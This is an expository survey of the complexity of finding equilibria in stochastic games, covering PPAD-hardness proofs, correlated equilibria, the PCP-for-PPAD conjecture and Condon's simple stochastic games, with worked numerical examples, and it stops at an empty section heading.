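Both proofs start from a generalised circuit, whose nodes each hold a number between 0 and 1. Each gate sets its output node from at most two inputs, for example by adding them, rescaling them or testing which is larger. The circuit may contain loops, so it cannot always be evaluated gate by gate from its inputs as an ordinary circuit can. For example, if one gate requires y = 1 − x and another requires x = y, the only solution is x = y = 1/2. Rubinstein proved that finding a solution is PPAD-complete even if every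 gate may be off by a small constant.

In the game, each node becomes a state with two actions, 0 and 1, and the node's number is the probability that the state's owner chooses 1. Daskalakis and colleagues use helper states to make these probabilities satisfy the gates. Suppose state v's probability should be the average of two others. The helper's owner chooses between a route to v, whose reward depends on v's probability, and a route whose reward depends on the other two. If v's probability is too high, the route to v gives the larger reward, and the rewards are set so that v's owner then prefers action 0. The probability would then be 0, which contradicts its being too high. If it is too low, v's owner prefers action 1, which leads to a similar contradiction. In equilibrium, v's probability must therefore be the average, up to a small error.

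### Two gates in numbers

Hansen and Nie found a simpler proof, which starts from a problem that Deligkas and colleagues introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). In this problem, each node has the value 0, 1 or undefined, and there are three kinds of gate, NOT, OR and PURIFY. A NOT gate must flip 0 and 1, but if its input is undefined, its output can be anything.

Hansen and Nie's game uses the same rewards in every state that represents a node. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 to the player who doesn't own the state, and all other rewards are 0. They read a state as 0 if its owner chooses action 1 with probability at most about 0.049, as 1 if the probability is at least about 0.931, and otherwise as undefined. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor 1/2, a reward of 1 in the next round adds 1/4 to a player's payoff.

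In a NOT gate, player 1 owns the output v and player 2 owns the input u. In v, action 0 leads to u, and action 1 leads to a fixed reward for player 1, after which nobody earns anything more. With a fixed reward of 0.64, action 1 is worth 0.64/4 = 0.16. If player 2 chooses action 1 in u with probability p, action 0 is worth at least p/4. Since the players alternate, player 1's later rewards can add at most 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12.

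The table shows the possible results in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.0005.

| Value of u | Worth of action 0 in v | Worth of action 1 in v | Probability of action 1 in v | Value of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 0.096 | 0.16 | At least 0.992 | 1 |
| 1 | At least 0.232 | 0.16 | At most 0.007 | 0 |
| Undefined | May be above or below 0.16 | 0.16 | Anything | Anything |

The bounds in the fourth column come from how much a player loses by choosing a wrong action. If u is 0, player 1 loses at least 0.064 by choosing action 0 in v. If player 1 chooses it with probability q, the loss is at least 0.064q. In the equilibrium this loss can be no more than 0.0005, so q is below 0.008.

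The proof needs more than NOT and OR gates, because leaving every node undefined satisfies all of them. It also uses PURIFY gates, which have one input u and two outputs. At least one output must be 0 or 1, and if the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. In each output state, action 1 leads to u and action 0 leads to a fixed reward. This reward is 0.88 (worth 0.22) for the first output and 0.44 (worth 0.11) for the second.

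If the probability in u is 0.5, which represents an undefined value, going to u is worth between 0.125 and 0.208. The fixed reward is better in the first output state, so that output is 0. Going to u is better in the second, so that output is 1. The two fixed rewards act as a high and a low threshold, and no input can be close to both.

The OR gate tolerates the least error, so it determines the final bound. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, where the largest possible payoff is 1. This holds even if the two players strictly alternate and have at most two actions in each state. Approximate equilibria of these games may still be easy to find at larger errors, such as 0.01.

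### Getting down to two players

Connecting the gates is easy if every state has its own player. With fewer players, one gate may require a state to reward its owner for a particular action while another requires it to give no reward. Daskalakis and colleagues note that five players are enough to avoid such conflicts. To reduce the number of players to two, they rebuild the circuit so that they can colour its gates according to compatible rewards.

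Hansen and Nie avoid this step because Pure-Circuit stays PPAD-complete when the nodes split into two groups and every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. They assign one group to each player, so a player earns rewards only in the other player's states, and the same reward rule works everywhere.

### Correlated recommendations

Finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game becomes easy if a mediator can coordinate the players, as a traffic light does for two drivers at a crossing. The light picks a pair of actions, such as "you go, you wait", and shows each driver their own part. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over such pairs in which neither driver would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the light and always take the same action. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 unknown probabilities and 20 of these no-gain conditions,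 all linear, so a linear program finds a solution quickly.

A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game has one distribution over joint actions for each state. Finding one is PPAD-hard, even in turn-based games. Because only one player acts at a time in these games, players can ignore the mediator and randomise on their own with the same probabilities without changing any payoff. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a turn-based game therefore gives a stationary Nash equilibrium, and the hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues applies to both.

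This argument left open whether correlation makes equilibria easier to find in games where it can make a difference. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete in two-player games where both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the next state. This holds even with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16.

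Their game again simulates a Pure-Circuit instance. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it must copy the controller whenever the controller's choice is nearly certain. The controller's reward depends mainly on the second player's action, so the controller cares about which state comes next. The copied actions then satisfy the gates even if the mediator strongly correlates the players' actions. Farina and colleagues also give an example where the correlated solution isn't close to a Nash equilibrium, so the problem is hard for reasons other than its solutions being close to Nash equilibria.

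Two related problems are easy. In the first, the controller has no influence on the rewards, so the other players can solve a one-shot problem in each state, and the controller then solves a Markov decision process. In the second, the mediator draws a complete set of stationary strategies before the game starts, and the players keep to it. Learning algorithms can find an equilibrium of this kind, but the initial draw links the players' behaviour in different states, and a mediator who starts afresh in every round can't reproduce these links.

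### Letting strategies depend on the round

Allowing strategies to depend on time also makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. Since later rewards count for less, Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after about ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) rounds, which changes the scaled payoffs by at most ε. For γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.01, this is 19 rounds.

The algorithm then works backwards. In the last round, each state is a one-shot game, and a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. This gives every state a value for each player. In each earlier round, the algorithm adds the discounted values of the next states to the current rewards and solves the resulting one-shot games. With two states and 19 rounds, it solves 38 small problems. None of them is circular, because each round's strategy depends only on later rounds.

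In a turn-based game, the algorithm picks the best action for the player who controls each state, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. These are its choices in the two-state game.

| Rounds left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in A | keep | send | send | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| Player 2 in B | keep | keep | send | send | keep | keep | keep | send |

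With one round left, keeping gives a reward of 1 and sending gives 0, so both players keep. With two rounds left, player 1 prefers to send, because a reward of 3 in B is worth 2.25 after discounting, compared with 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for staying in A. Player 2 starts sending with three rounds left, and player 1 goes back to keeping with four left.

As we add rounds, the choices go through the same cycle of best replies that rules out a positional equilibrium. They never settle, because a settled pattern would be a positional equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman used games like this one to show that this type of method, called value iteration, can't find stationary equilibria in general.

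If players move simultaneously and the goal is a Nash equilibrium, every step requires solving a PPAD problem instead of a linear program. Deng and colleagues considered this approach in an earlier version of their paper. It calls a PPAD subroutine at every state and round, and the strategies it produces depend on the round number. Their own method needs only one PPAD computation and gives a stationary equilibrium.

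Daskalakis and colleagues also study players who must learn the rules by playing. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, so trying them all is impractical. Their algorithm learns a time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium, and the number of trial runs it needs grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, not with the number of joint actions. The bound on trial runs is still large because it includes the tenth power of the number of rounds.

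A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out only deviations that a player chooses before seeing the mediator's recommendation. A correlated equilibrium also rules out deviations that depend on the recommendation, and finding one can be hard even in a single-round game. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) prove that it is PPAD-hard in games where strategies are points in a high-dimensional space and there are too many to list. For stochastic games that last a fixed number of rounds, they cite an efficient algorithm for any fixed number of players.

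### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

The difficulty of finding an exact stationary equilibrium in a turn-based game depends on the number of players. Hansen and Nie proved in October 2025 that the two-player problem is in PPAD, which makes it PPAD-complete. Every two-player turn-based game with rational rewards, probabilities and discount factor therefore has a stationary equilibrium in rational numbers.

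The main obstacle to showing that the problem is in PPAD is that a state's value to the player who doesn't own it is a sum of products, each multiplying an action's probability by its value. Both factors are unknown, whereas PPAD corresponds exactly to fixed points of functions that use only addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum and multiplication by constants.

Hansen and Nie get around this by searching only for the values and recovering the probabilities afterwards. In the equilibrium of the two-state game, A is worth 4 to player 1 and 16/3 to player 2, and B is worth 16/3 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. Suppose we know only these four numbers. In A, player 2 gets 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps and 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends. These average to 16/3, A's value to player 2, only if player 1 sends with probability 2/3. In B, player 1 gets 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends,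 so player 2 must send with probability 5/12 for the average to equal B's value to player 1, 16/3.

The values themselves are a fixed point of a simpler update. The owner of each state gets the value of their best action. If several actions are equally good for the owner, the other player's value can be any number between the lowest and highest values that these actions would give them. Some mix of the actions produces that number, and the update needs no products. Hansen and Nie conclude that Lemke's algorithm, a pivoting method related to the simplex method, can find these equilibria. It may take exponential time, but they suggest that such an algorithm could work well in practice.

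With three players, each state has two players who don't own it, and a single mix has to give both of them the right value, so the update can no longer choose the two values separately. Hansen and Nie show that this difficulty is real with a family of games in which three players in a ring take turns choosing whether to stop or continue.

In one of these games, with three players and a discount factor of 1/2, a player who stops gets 1, the next player in the ring gets −680/7 (about −97), and the remaining player gets 466/7 (about 67). So each player wants the next player to stop but not the one after that. In the only stationary equilibrium, every player continues with probability (1612 − 252√2)/1367, or about 0.9185. Because this number is irrational, the problem of finding an exact stationary equilibrium for three players isn't in PPAD.

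Adding a fourth player makes the problem SqrtSum-hard. This player watches the ring game and gets 1, 2 or 4 depending on whether the first, second or third player stops. In the example above, the fourth player's expected payoff is a rational number plus a positive rational multiple of √2, or about 0.1246. The same construction works for other whole numbers a, with √a in place of √2.

To compare √a₁ + … + √aₙ with a whole number t, the reduction builds one ring game for each aᵢ. Player 4 starts by choosing between a lottery over these games and a fixed reward. The lottery's probabilities give each square root the same weight, and the fixed reward equals what the lottery would be worth if the sum were exactly t. Once a fast test has ruled out exact equality, player 4 must choose the better option with certainty in equilibrium, and this choice shows whether the sum is larger than t.

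Ummels and Wojtczak reduced SqrtSum to the problem of deciding whether an equilibrium with a particular payoff exists. In this reduction, any stationary equilibrium reveals the answer to the SqrtSum instance, so finding one is hard. Finding an approximate equilibrium of the same games is still in PPAD, since player 4 may choose the worse option if the difference is smaller than ε.

### Results that need the PCP theorem for PPAD

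None of the hardness results above relies on a conjecture about circuits. They apply to equilibria that hold from every starting state, which Daskalakis and colleagues call "perfect". A weaker definition picks the starting state at random and limits only the average gain from deviating.

A small average error allows a large error at a few states. If a game has 1,000 equally likely starting states and the allowed average error is 0.0001, a player can gain 0.1 by deviating when play starts in one state, as long as there is no gain from the other starting states. So if each state represents part of a circuit, some gates may fail, and with a constant average error the number of failed gates can grow in proportion to the size of the circuit.

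Allowing a few gates to be broken might make the problem much easier. If breaking them removes every loop, a program can evaluate the remaining circuit from start to finish. However, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, due to Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, states that for some constants ε and δ, it is still PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates, each up to an error of ε. It is the counterpart of the PCP theorem for NP, which shows that satisfying most clauses of a formula can be as hard as satisfying all of them.

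Daskalakis and colleagues and Farina and colleagues obtained the same pattern of results.

| Equilibrium condition | Error | Does PPAD-hardness need PCP for PPAD? |
|---|---|---|
| From every state | Constant | No |
| On average over starting states | Shrinks polynomially with the size of the game | No |
| On average over starting states | Constant | Yes |

The second row avoids the conjecture because the error is too small to hide even one bad state.

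The original conjecture requires a quasilinear reduction from End of the Line, in which the circuit is larger than the input by at most a polylogarithmic factor. Daskalakis and colleagues need only a weaker version, which allows a polynomial-size reduction. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the conjecture is equivalent to a version for Pure-Circuit, the form that Farina and colleagues use.

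In October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of proofs by an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among them. A quasilinear reduction is also polynomial, so this theorem proves both versions of the conjecture, and the last row of the table no longer depends on it. Finding a stationary equilibrium is then PPAD-hard at constant error, even if the equilibrium condition holds only on average.

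Some papers from the same month still present these results as conditional. Anagnostides and colleagues use the theorem for one of their own results but say they will treat it as an assumption until human experts have verified the proof. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also lists the constant-error result for average equilibria as depending on the conjecture.

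## Simple stochastic games: why they lie in NP and in coNP

In the PPAD-hard games above, the players' interests only partly conflict. When two players with directly opposed interests take turns, solving the game means finding, for each state, the probability that a particular player wins if both play optimally. In *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), Anne Condon reduced this case to a very simple model and proved that its basic yes-or-no question is in both NP and coNP.

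### Condon's game

In a simple stochastic game, a token moves around a directed graph. The game ends if the token reaches either of two vertices, the 1-sink and the 0-sink. Every other vertex has two outgoing edges. The max player chooses the edge at max vertices, the min player chooses it at min vertices, and a fair coin flip determines it at average vertices. The max player wins if the token reaches the 1-sink. The min player wins if it reaches the 0-sink or if the game never ends.

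The value of a vertex is the probability that the max player wins from there when both players play optimally. Condon's question is whether the value of the start vertex is above 1/2.

The following game has four vertices besides the sinks. Each letter stands for both a vertex and its value.

| Vertex | Kind | Edges lead to | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | max | u, w | a = max(u, w) | 2/3 |
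| b | min | u, w | b = min(u, w) | 1/3 |
| u | average | 1-sink, b | u = (1 + b)/2 | 2/3 |
| w | average | 0-sink, a | w = (0 + a)/2 | 1/3 |

All four equations hold. The larger of 2/3 and 1/3 is 2/3, and the smaller is 1/3. The average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3, and the average of 0 and 2/3 is 1/3. The answer to Condon's question is therefore yes if the game starts at a and no if it starts at b.

We can confirm the value of a by following the token. The max player moves it to u, where the coin ends the game with a win half the time and otherwise sends the token to b. The min player moves it to w, where the coin ends the game with a loss or sends the token back to a. On each trip around this loop, the max player wins with probability 1/2 and loses with probability 1/4, and the token returns to a with probability 1/4. A win is twice as likely as a loss, so the max player wins with probability 2/3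 overall.

### One solution, and why it is the value

The equations in the table are Shapley's, without payments along the way or a stopping probability. Starting from zero everywhere, the Bellman operator gives these numbers:

| Updates | a | b | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 5/8 | 5/16 |
| 12 | 21/32 | 21/64 | 21/32 | 21/64 |

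If two guesses differ by at most d, then after one update they differ by at most d/2 at u and w, because a sink supplies half of each average. The next update carries this bound over to a and b. Two updates therefore at least halve the largest difference, so the operator has exactly one fixed point.

The same holds for any stopping game, meaning one that ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. If the game has n vertices, the token has some chance of reaching a sink within n moves, so n updates always shrink the largest difference. The shrinkage may be tiny, but it guarantees a unique solution.

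The solution also gives each player a strategy. Suppose the max player always moves to the neighbour with the larger number. Then the number at the token's current vertex doesn't change after a move from a max vertex. It stays the same in expectation after a move from an average vertex, and stays the same or goes up after a move from a min vertex. Its expected value therefore never falls below the starting number. When the game ends, the number is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the max player wins with probability at least the starting number.

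This works against any opponent, including one who randomises or remembers the whole history. By the same reasoning, a min player who always moves to the smaller number holds the max player to at most the starting number. Therefore, the solution of the equations is the list of values, and both players have optimal positional strategies.

The two-state discounted game above had no positional equilibrium because the players' best replies formed a cycle. That can't happen in a simple stochastic game. The proof in Srivathsan's *Simple Stochastic Games*, lecture notes based on Condon's paper, starts with any positional strategy of the max player and lets the min player reply optimally. If the max player could move to a neighbour with a higher value at some vertex, switching to it raises the value there and lowers no other value, even after the min player adjusts.

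For example, if the max player always moves from a to w, the token never reaches the 1-sink from a, so a and w have value 0. The value of b is also 0 because the min player can move from b to w, and the value of u is 1/2. If the max player switches to moving from a to u, the value of a rises from 0 to 2/3.

### Games that may never end

If a game can go on forever, its equations may have many solutions. Consider a max vertex x with one edge to itself and one to an average vertex that leads to the two sinks. The value of x is 1/2, but every number from 1/2 to 1 satisfies x = max(x, 1/2). Even a player who knows the correct values can choose the wrong edge, because both edges lead to a vertex of value 1/2, but a player who always stays at x never wins.

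A similar problem arises if we change two edges in the main example so that a leads to b instead of u, and b leads to a instead of w. The min player can now send the token from b to a every time. The only route to the 1-sink goes through b and then u, so the max player never wins from a or b, and both have value 0. But the equations also allow a = b = x for any x between 0 and 1, with u = (1 + x)/2 and w = x/2.

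Condon's solution is to add a tiny chance of halting to every move. *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games* (Dieckelmann, 2007) describes a construction that does this by replacing each edge with a chain of m average vertices. Each coin toss either sends the token to its destination or leads to another toss, and if all m tosses fail, the token goes to the 0-sink. Each move therefore ends the game with probability β = 2⁻ᵐ, so the game is stopping.

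If we follow only the original vertices, each update now multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most 1 − β, as in Shapley's games with a positive stopping probability. The false solutions disappear in the modified example because if a were positive, it would have to be smaller than b, and b would have to be smaller than a, so both must be 0.

A large halting chance would distort the values. In the original example, a halting chance of 1% per move lowers a from 0.667 to about 0.645. Dieckelmann adds m = 9n vertices to each edge of a game with n vertices. The example has six vertices, including the sinks, and eight edges, so each edge gets 54 extra vertices and the new game has 438 vertices. The halting chance is then 2⁻⁵⁴ per move, and the values change by at most 2⁻³⁶.

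The new game's size is quadratic in the size of the original, according to *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochatic Games* (2014). A polynomial-time algorithm for stopping games would therefore solve all simple stochastic games, as *Simple Stochastic Stopping Games* (2024) points out.

### Values are short fractions

The halting chance must be small enough not to change the answer to Condon's question. This is possible because the values of a simple stochastic game can't be arbitrarily close to 1/2 without equaling it.

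Once both players fix positional strategies, the values satisfy a system of linear equations. In the main example, these are a = u, b = w, u = (1 + b)/2 and w = a/2. If we double each equation to remove the halves, Cramer's rule gives every value as a ratio of two determinants with integer entries, such as a = 8/12.

The denominator is the determinant of a matrix of whole numbers, and the absolute values in each of its n rows add up to at most 4. A determinant can't exceed the product of these row sums, so the denominator is at most 4ⁿ. Writing down a value's numerator and denominator therefore takes only about 4n binary digits.

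A fraction with denominator at most 4ⁿ is either exactly 1/2 or at least 1/(2 · 4ⁿ) away from it. Adding the halting chance only creates new ways for the max player to lose, so it can only lower the values, and it lowers them by at most 2⁻⁶ⁿ, which is smaller than this gap. Values above 1/2 therefore stay above 1/2 and the rest stay at or below it, so Condon's question has the same answer in both games.

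Positional strategies that are optimal in the stopping game are also optimal in the original game. Two different values in the original game are at least 4⁻²ⁿ apart, which is more than the total error from the halting chance. So if a player could gain by switching to another positional strategy in the original game, the same switch would also be a gain in the stopping game. Checking positional switches is enough, because a player who faces a fixed positional strategy can't do better by using memory or randomising.

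### The certificate

The list of values for the stopping version of the game is therefore a short proof of either answer. The checker builds that version, tests every equation, and looks at the value of the start vertex. The answer is yes if that value is above 1/2 and no otherwise.

The main example is already a stopping game, so the list (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3) serves as its certificate. The checker answers yes for a and no for b from the same four numbers. No false list can pass the check. For example, someone who wants a yes for b might set b = 0.6. The equation for u then requires u = 0.8, so w must be 0.6 for b to equal the smaller of u and w. But then the equation for w requires a = 1.2, while the equation for a requires a = 0.8.

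If we applied the halting construction to a six-vertex game, the certificate would contain 438 fractions and take up less than 100 kilobytes. The certificate's length and the time needed to check it both grow polynomially in n, so the question is in NP and in coNP.

Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games*, observed that the proof also places the problem in UP and coUP. UP contains the problems in NP for which every "yes" answer has exactly one certificate that the checker accepts, and coUP is the same for "no" answers. Satisfying assignments don't meet this condition, because a formula may have many of them. The equations of a stopping game have only one solution, so the list is the only acceptable certificate if its fractions are in lowest terms.

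A game has only one list of values, but it can have many optimal strategies. If two neighbours of a max vertex have the same value, the max player can choose either one.

### Why NP-completeness is implausible

The argument against NP-hardness for stationary equilibria of discounted games also applies to Condon's problem. If a polynomial-time reduction turned 3-SAT formulas into simple stochastic games, then for any unsatisfiable formula, the list of the game's values would be a short proof that the formula has no solution, and NP would equal coNP.

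In the decades after 1992, theorists therefore expected no proof of NP-hardness. But membership in both classes doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm. It only shows that answers are easy to check once someone has found the values. Condon noted in 1992 that none of the algorithms proposed since Shapley's 1953 paper was known to run in polynomial time. Researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm only in autumn 2026, so NP-completeness would now imply that P equals NP.

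### Games that lack one kind of vertex

The difficulty in Condon's problem comes from combining two players with chance. Without average vertices, an algorithm can find every value by working backwards from the 1-sink. It marks the 1-sink, then repeatedly marks each max vertex that has a marked neighbour and each min vertex whose neighbours are both marked. When no more vertices can be marked, the marked vertices have value 1 and all others have value 0.

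Without min vertices, the game is a Markov decision process, and linear programming solves it. The maximum of two numbers is the smallest number that is at least as large as both. The program therefore requires the value of each max vertex to be at least the value of each of its neighbours, and the value of each average vertex to be at least the average of its neighbours' values, and then minimises the sum of all values.

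If b is a max vertex in the main example, the program requires b ≥ u and u ≥ (1 + b)/2, so b must be 1. The solution is a = b = u = 1 and w = 1/2. The max player can keep moving from b to u until the coin shows a win.

In a stopping game without max vertices, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the sum. If a and b are both min vertices, the solution is a = b = w = 0 and u = 1/2.

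When a game has both kinds of vertex, the program has to push a down to the larger of u and w and push b up to the smaller of them, and these goals conflict. In the main example, minimising the sum of the values gives a = 1/2 and b = 0, because nothing holds b up. Maximising the sum gives a = 1 and b = 1/2, because nothing holds a down.

We can also use a strategy as the certificate and check it by linear programming. To prove that a is worth more than 1/2, we name the max player's strategy, "from a, move to u". With that strategy fixed, only the min player has choices left, and we can use a linear program to check that the min player can't push the probability below 2/3. To prove that b is worth at most 1/2, we name the min player's strategy, "from b, move to w". This proves directly that the problem is in NP and coNP, but it needs a different strategy for each answer, and it doesn't show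 that the problem is in UP.

### Discounted and mean-payoff games

Condon's model is simple, but it can represent games with rewards. In a mean-payoff game, the players collect rewards forever and care about the long-run average. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) uses a cycle of three reductions to prove that three kinds of two-player zero-sum turn-based game are equally hard to solve, up to polynomial factors: simple stochastic games, discounted games, and mean-payoff games with chance moves.

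The first reduction replaces a mean-payoff game with a discounted game whose discount factor γ is extremely close to 1. Once both players fix positional strategies, each payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in 1 − γ, so comparing two strategy pairs means finding the sign of a polynomial with integer coefficients. If no coefficient exceeds R in absolute value, the sign can't change while 1 − γ is between 0 and 1/(2R). Strategies that are optimal for any such γ are therefore also optimal for the long-run average.

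For a game with 10 states and numbers up to 10, the bound of Gurvich and Miltersen sets the discount factor γ to 1 minus about 10⁻²²⁰. This γ barely discounts future payoffs, but written as a fraction, its denominator has only 221 decimal digits. The reduction works because the length of γ grows polynomially in the size of the game.

To turn a discounted game into a simple stochastic game, we first rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After an action with reward r, the token continues with probability γ, moves to the 1-sink with probability (1 − γ)r, and moves to the 0-sink otherwise. With γ = 3/4 and r = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If the reward in round t is r, the token reaches the 1-sink in that round with probability γ^(t−1) · (1 − γ) · r, so the total probability of winning is (1 − γ) times the discounted payoff.

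This step uses probabilities other than 1/2, but Zwick and Paterson had already shown that fair coins can simulate them. For example, tossing two coins, and starting again if both come up tails, gives three equally likely outcomes.

The last reduction turns a simple stochastic game into a mean-payoff game. The 1-sink gives a payoff of 1 in every round forever, and all other vertices give 0. The long-run average is then 1 if the token reaches the 1-sink and 0 otherwise.

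Simple stochastic games contain no large numbers, so the cycle of reductions shows that a mean-payoff game with rewards in the billions is no harder, up to polynomial factors, than one with rewards of 0 and 1. This was surprising because algorithms that are fast when the rewards are small had long been known for mean-payoff games without chance moves. An algorithm of that kind for games with chance moves would have solved Condon's problem too, so Gurvich and Miltersen read their theorem as a hardness result in 2008. Since autumn 2026, the same reductions lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all of these games.

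*The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (Andersson and Miltersen, 2009) extended the equivalence to stochastic parity games and to games with different payoffs at different terminal states. According to *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024), an algorithm for Condon's yes-or-no question about stopping games is enough to find the values and optimal strategies of a stochastic mean-payoff game.

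This is because we can find a value by asking the question repeatedly with different thresholds. To ask whether b is worth more than 1/4, we add a chance move that sends the token to b with probability 2/3 and to the 1-sink with probability 1/3. The new start vertex is worth more than 1/2 exactly when b is worth more than 1/4. In the example, b is worth 1/3, so the new start vertex is worth 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/9 and the answer is yes. Each question halves the range of possible values, and since different values are at least 4⁻²ⁿ apart, about 4n questions determine the value.

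Knowing the values of a game doesn't always make optimal strategies easy to find. In a stopping game, each player can move to the neighbour with the best value. In a mean-payoff game whose vertices all have value 0, the values give no information about where to move. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) proved in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that for games without chance moves, knowing every value makes optimal strategies no easier to find, up to polynomial factors. Even an optimal strategy for one player doesn't help to find one for the other. The best reply to the known strategy is easy to compute, but it may do badly against other strategies.

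### Parity games

Computer scientists use parity games to check whether a system that runs indefinitely meets its specification. Each vertex has a whole number called its priority, and play goes on forever. One player, Eve, wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and her opponent, Adam, wins if it is odd.

Chatterjee and Fijalkow turn a parity game without chance moves into a simple stochastic game by adding a small chance of ending at every vertex. When the game ends this way, the token goes to the 1-sink if the vertex has an even priority and to the 0-sink if it has an odd one. They renumber the vertices so that all priorities are different and at least 4, and a vertex with priority j then ends the game with probability 2⁻ʲ.

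Lower priorities therefore matter more. If both players use positional strategies, the token follows a path into a cycle and stays there. Suppose the lowest priority on the cycle is even, and P is the chance of ending at that vertex. The odd priorities on the cycle are all higher, and the chances of ending at vertices with those priorities add up to at most P/2 + P/8 + P/32 + … = 2P/3. If the token reaches the cycle, Eve therefore wins with probability at least 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

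The probability that the game ends before the token reaches the cycle is at most 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. Eve therefore wins with probability at least 7/8 × 3/5 = 0.525. If the lowest priority is odd, the same calculation shows that Adam wins with probability at least 0.525. So Eve wins the parity game exactly when the value of the new game is at least 1/2.

Chance moves complicate this, because the token no longer settles into a simple cycle. Suppose the token reaches the vertex with the lowest priority only after 20 heads in a row. This takes about two million tosses on average, and the game would almost certainly end at another vertex first. For this reason, Chatterjee and Fijalkow could not extend their construction to stochastic parity games, although they believed an extension was possible.

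Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025) did so in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*. They kept the construction but chose much smaller probabilities, which still take only polynomially many digits to write. Any optimal strategy in the new game is also optimal in the parity game. Earlier reductions had gone through mean-payoff and discounted games. Berthon and colleagues doubt that their reduction will be very efficient in practice, because the probabilities are so small, but it lets any solver for simple stochastic games handle stochastic parity games.

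### Equations that are harder than games

The equations of a simple stochastic game combine maximums, minimums and averages. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, asked which features of these equations keep the problem out of reach of NP-hardness proofs. They allow any linear expressions instead of averages, and ask whether the system has a solution in which a particular unknown is below a given threshold. They consider four conditions:

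- Halting: whichever options the maximums and minimums pick, repeated updates forget the starting guess.
- Non-negative: no coefficient or constant is negative.
- Bounded sums: the coefficients and the constant in each linear expression add up to at most 1.
- One operator: the system contains only maximums or only minimums.

Simple stochastic games meet the second and third conditions, and Condon's construction lets us assume the first. The table shows how the difficulty changes.

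| Conditions that hold | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Non-negative, bounded sums, one operator | Polynomial time |
| Halting, non-negative, one operator | Polynomial time |
| Non-negative, bounded sums | Equivalent to simple stochastic games |
| Halting only | In UP and coUP; at least as hard as simple stochastic games |
| Non-negative, one operator | NP-complete |
| Bounded sums, one operator | NP-complete |

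Halting guarantees a unique solution, which is enough to put the problem in UP and coUP. Without halting, a solution below the threshold still proves that the answer is "yes", but proving "no" requires showing that no solution is below the threshold, and there may be exponentially many solutions.

These solutions can encode a hard problem. The equation x = min(1, 2x + 1) has exactly two solutions, 1 and −1, so x can represent which of two sides an item goes on. To split items worth 1, 2 and 3 into two sets of equal value, as in the game that Hansen and Sølvsten describe, we use one such unknown per item and add the equation s = s + x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. The s cancels, so the weighted sum must be 0. The values 1, 1 and −1 work, but for items worth 1, 2 and 4 the system has no solution. The equations therefore encode the same NP-complete problem as that game, even though they use only minimums and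 no negative coefficients.

The coefficient 2 in the first equation violates both the halting condition and the condition on sums. The condition on sums only limits the equations when the coefficients are also non-negative, as probabilities are. If negative coefficients are allowed, we can add an unknown z with the equation z = z/2, which forces z to be 0, and replace 2x + 1 with 2x + 1 − 2z. The coefficients and the constant then add up to 1, but the solutions are the same.

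Negative coefficients also let a system with only maximums represent both players of a simple stochastic game, because min(u, w) = −max(−u, −w). Halting systems with a single operator are therefore still at least as hard as Condon's problem, but they are easy when the coefficients are non-negative.

Halting systems differ from games in other ways. Consider the equations x = max(y, z), y = 1 − z and z = z/2 + 0.2. Their solution is x = y = 0.6 and z = 0.4. If we raise the constant 0.2 to 0.25, all three unknowns become 0.5, so x falls. In a game, increasing a payoff to the max player can never lower a value. The result may also depend on whether we pick the options for the minimums or the maximums first. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore had to prove that the solution is unique without relying on the usual arguments about games.

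The result for halting systems applies only if we know that the system halts. Checking whether it halts takes polynomial time when all coefficients are non-negative, but is coNP-hard when some may be negative. The polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games doesn't automatically solve these more general systems, because the known reductions turn games into systems, not systems into games.

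## Simple stochastic games within PPAD, CLS and UEOPL

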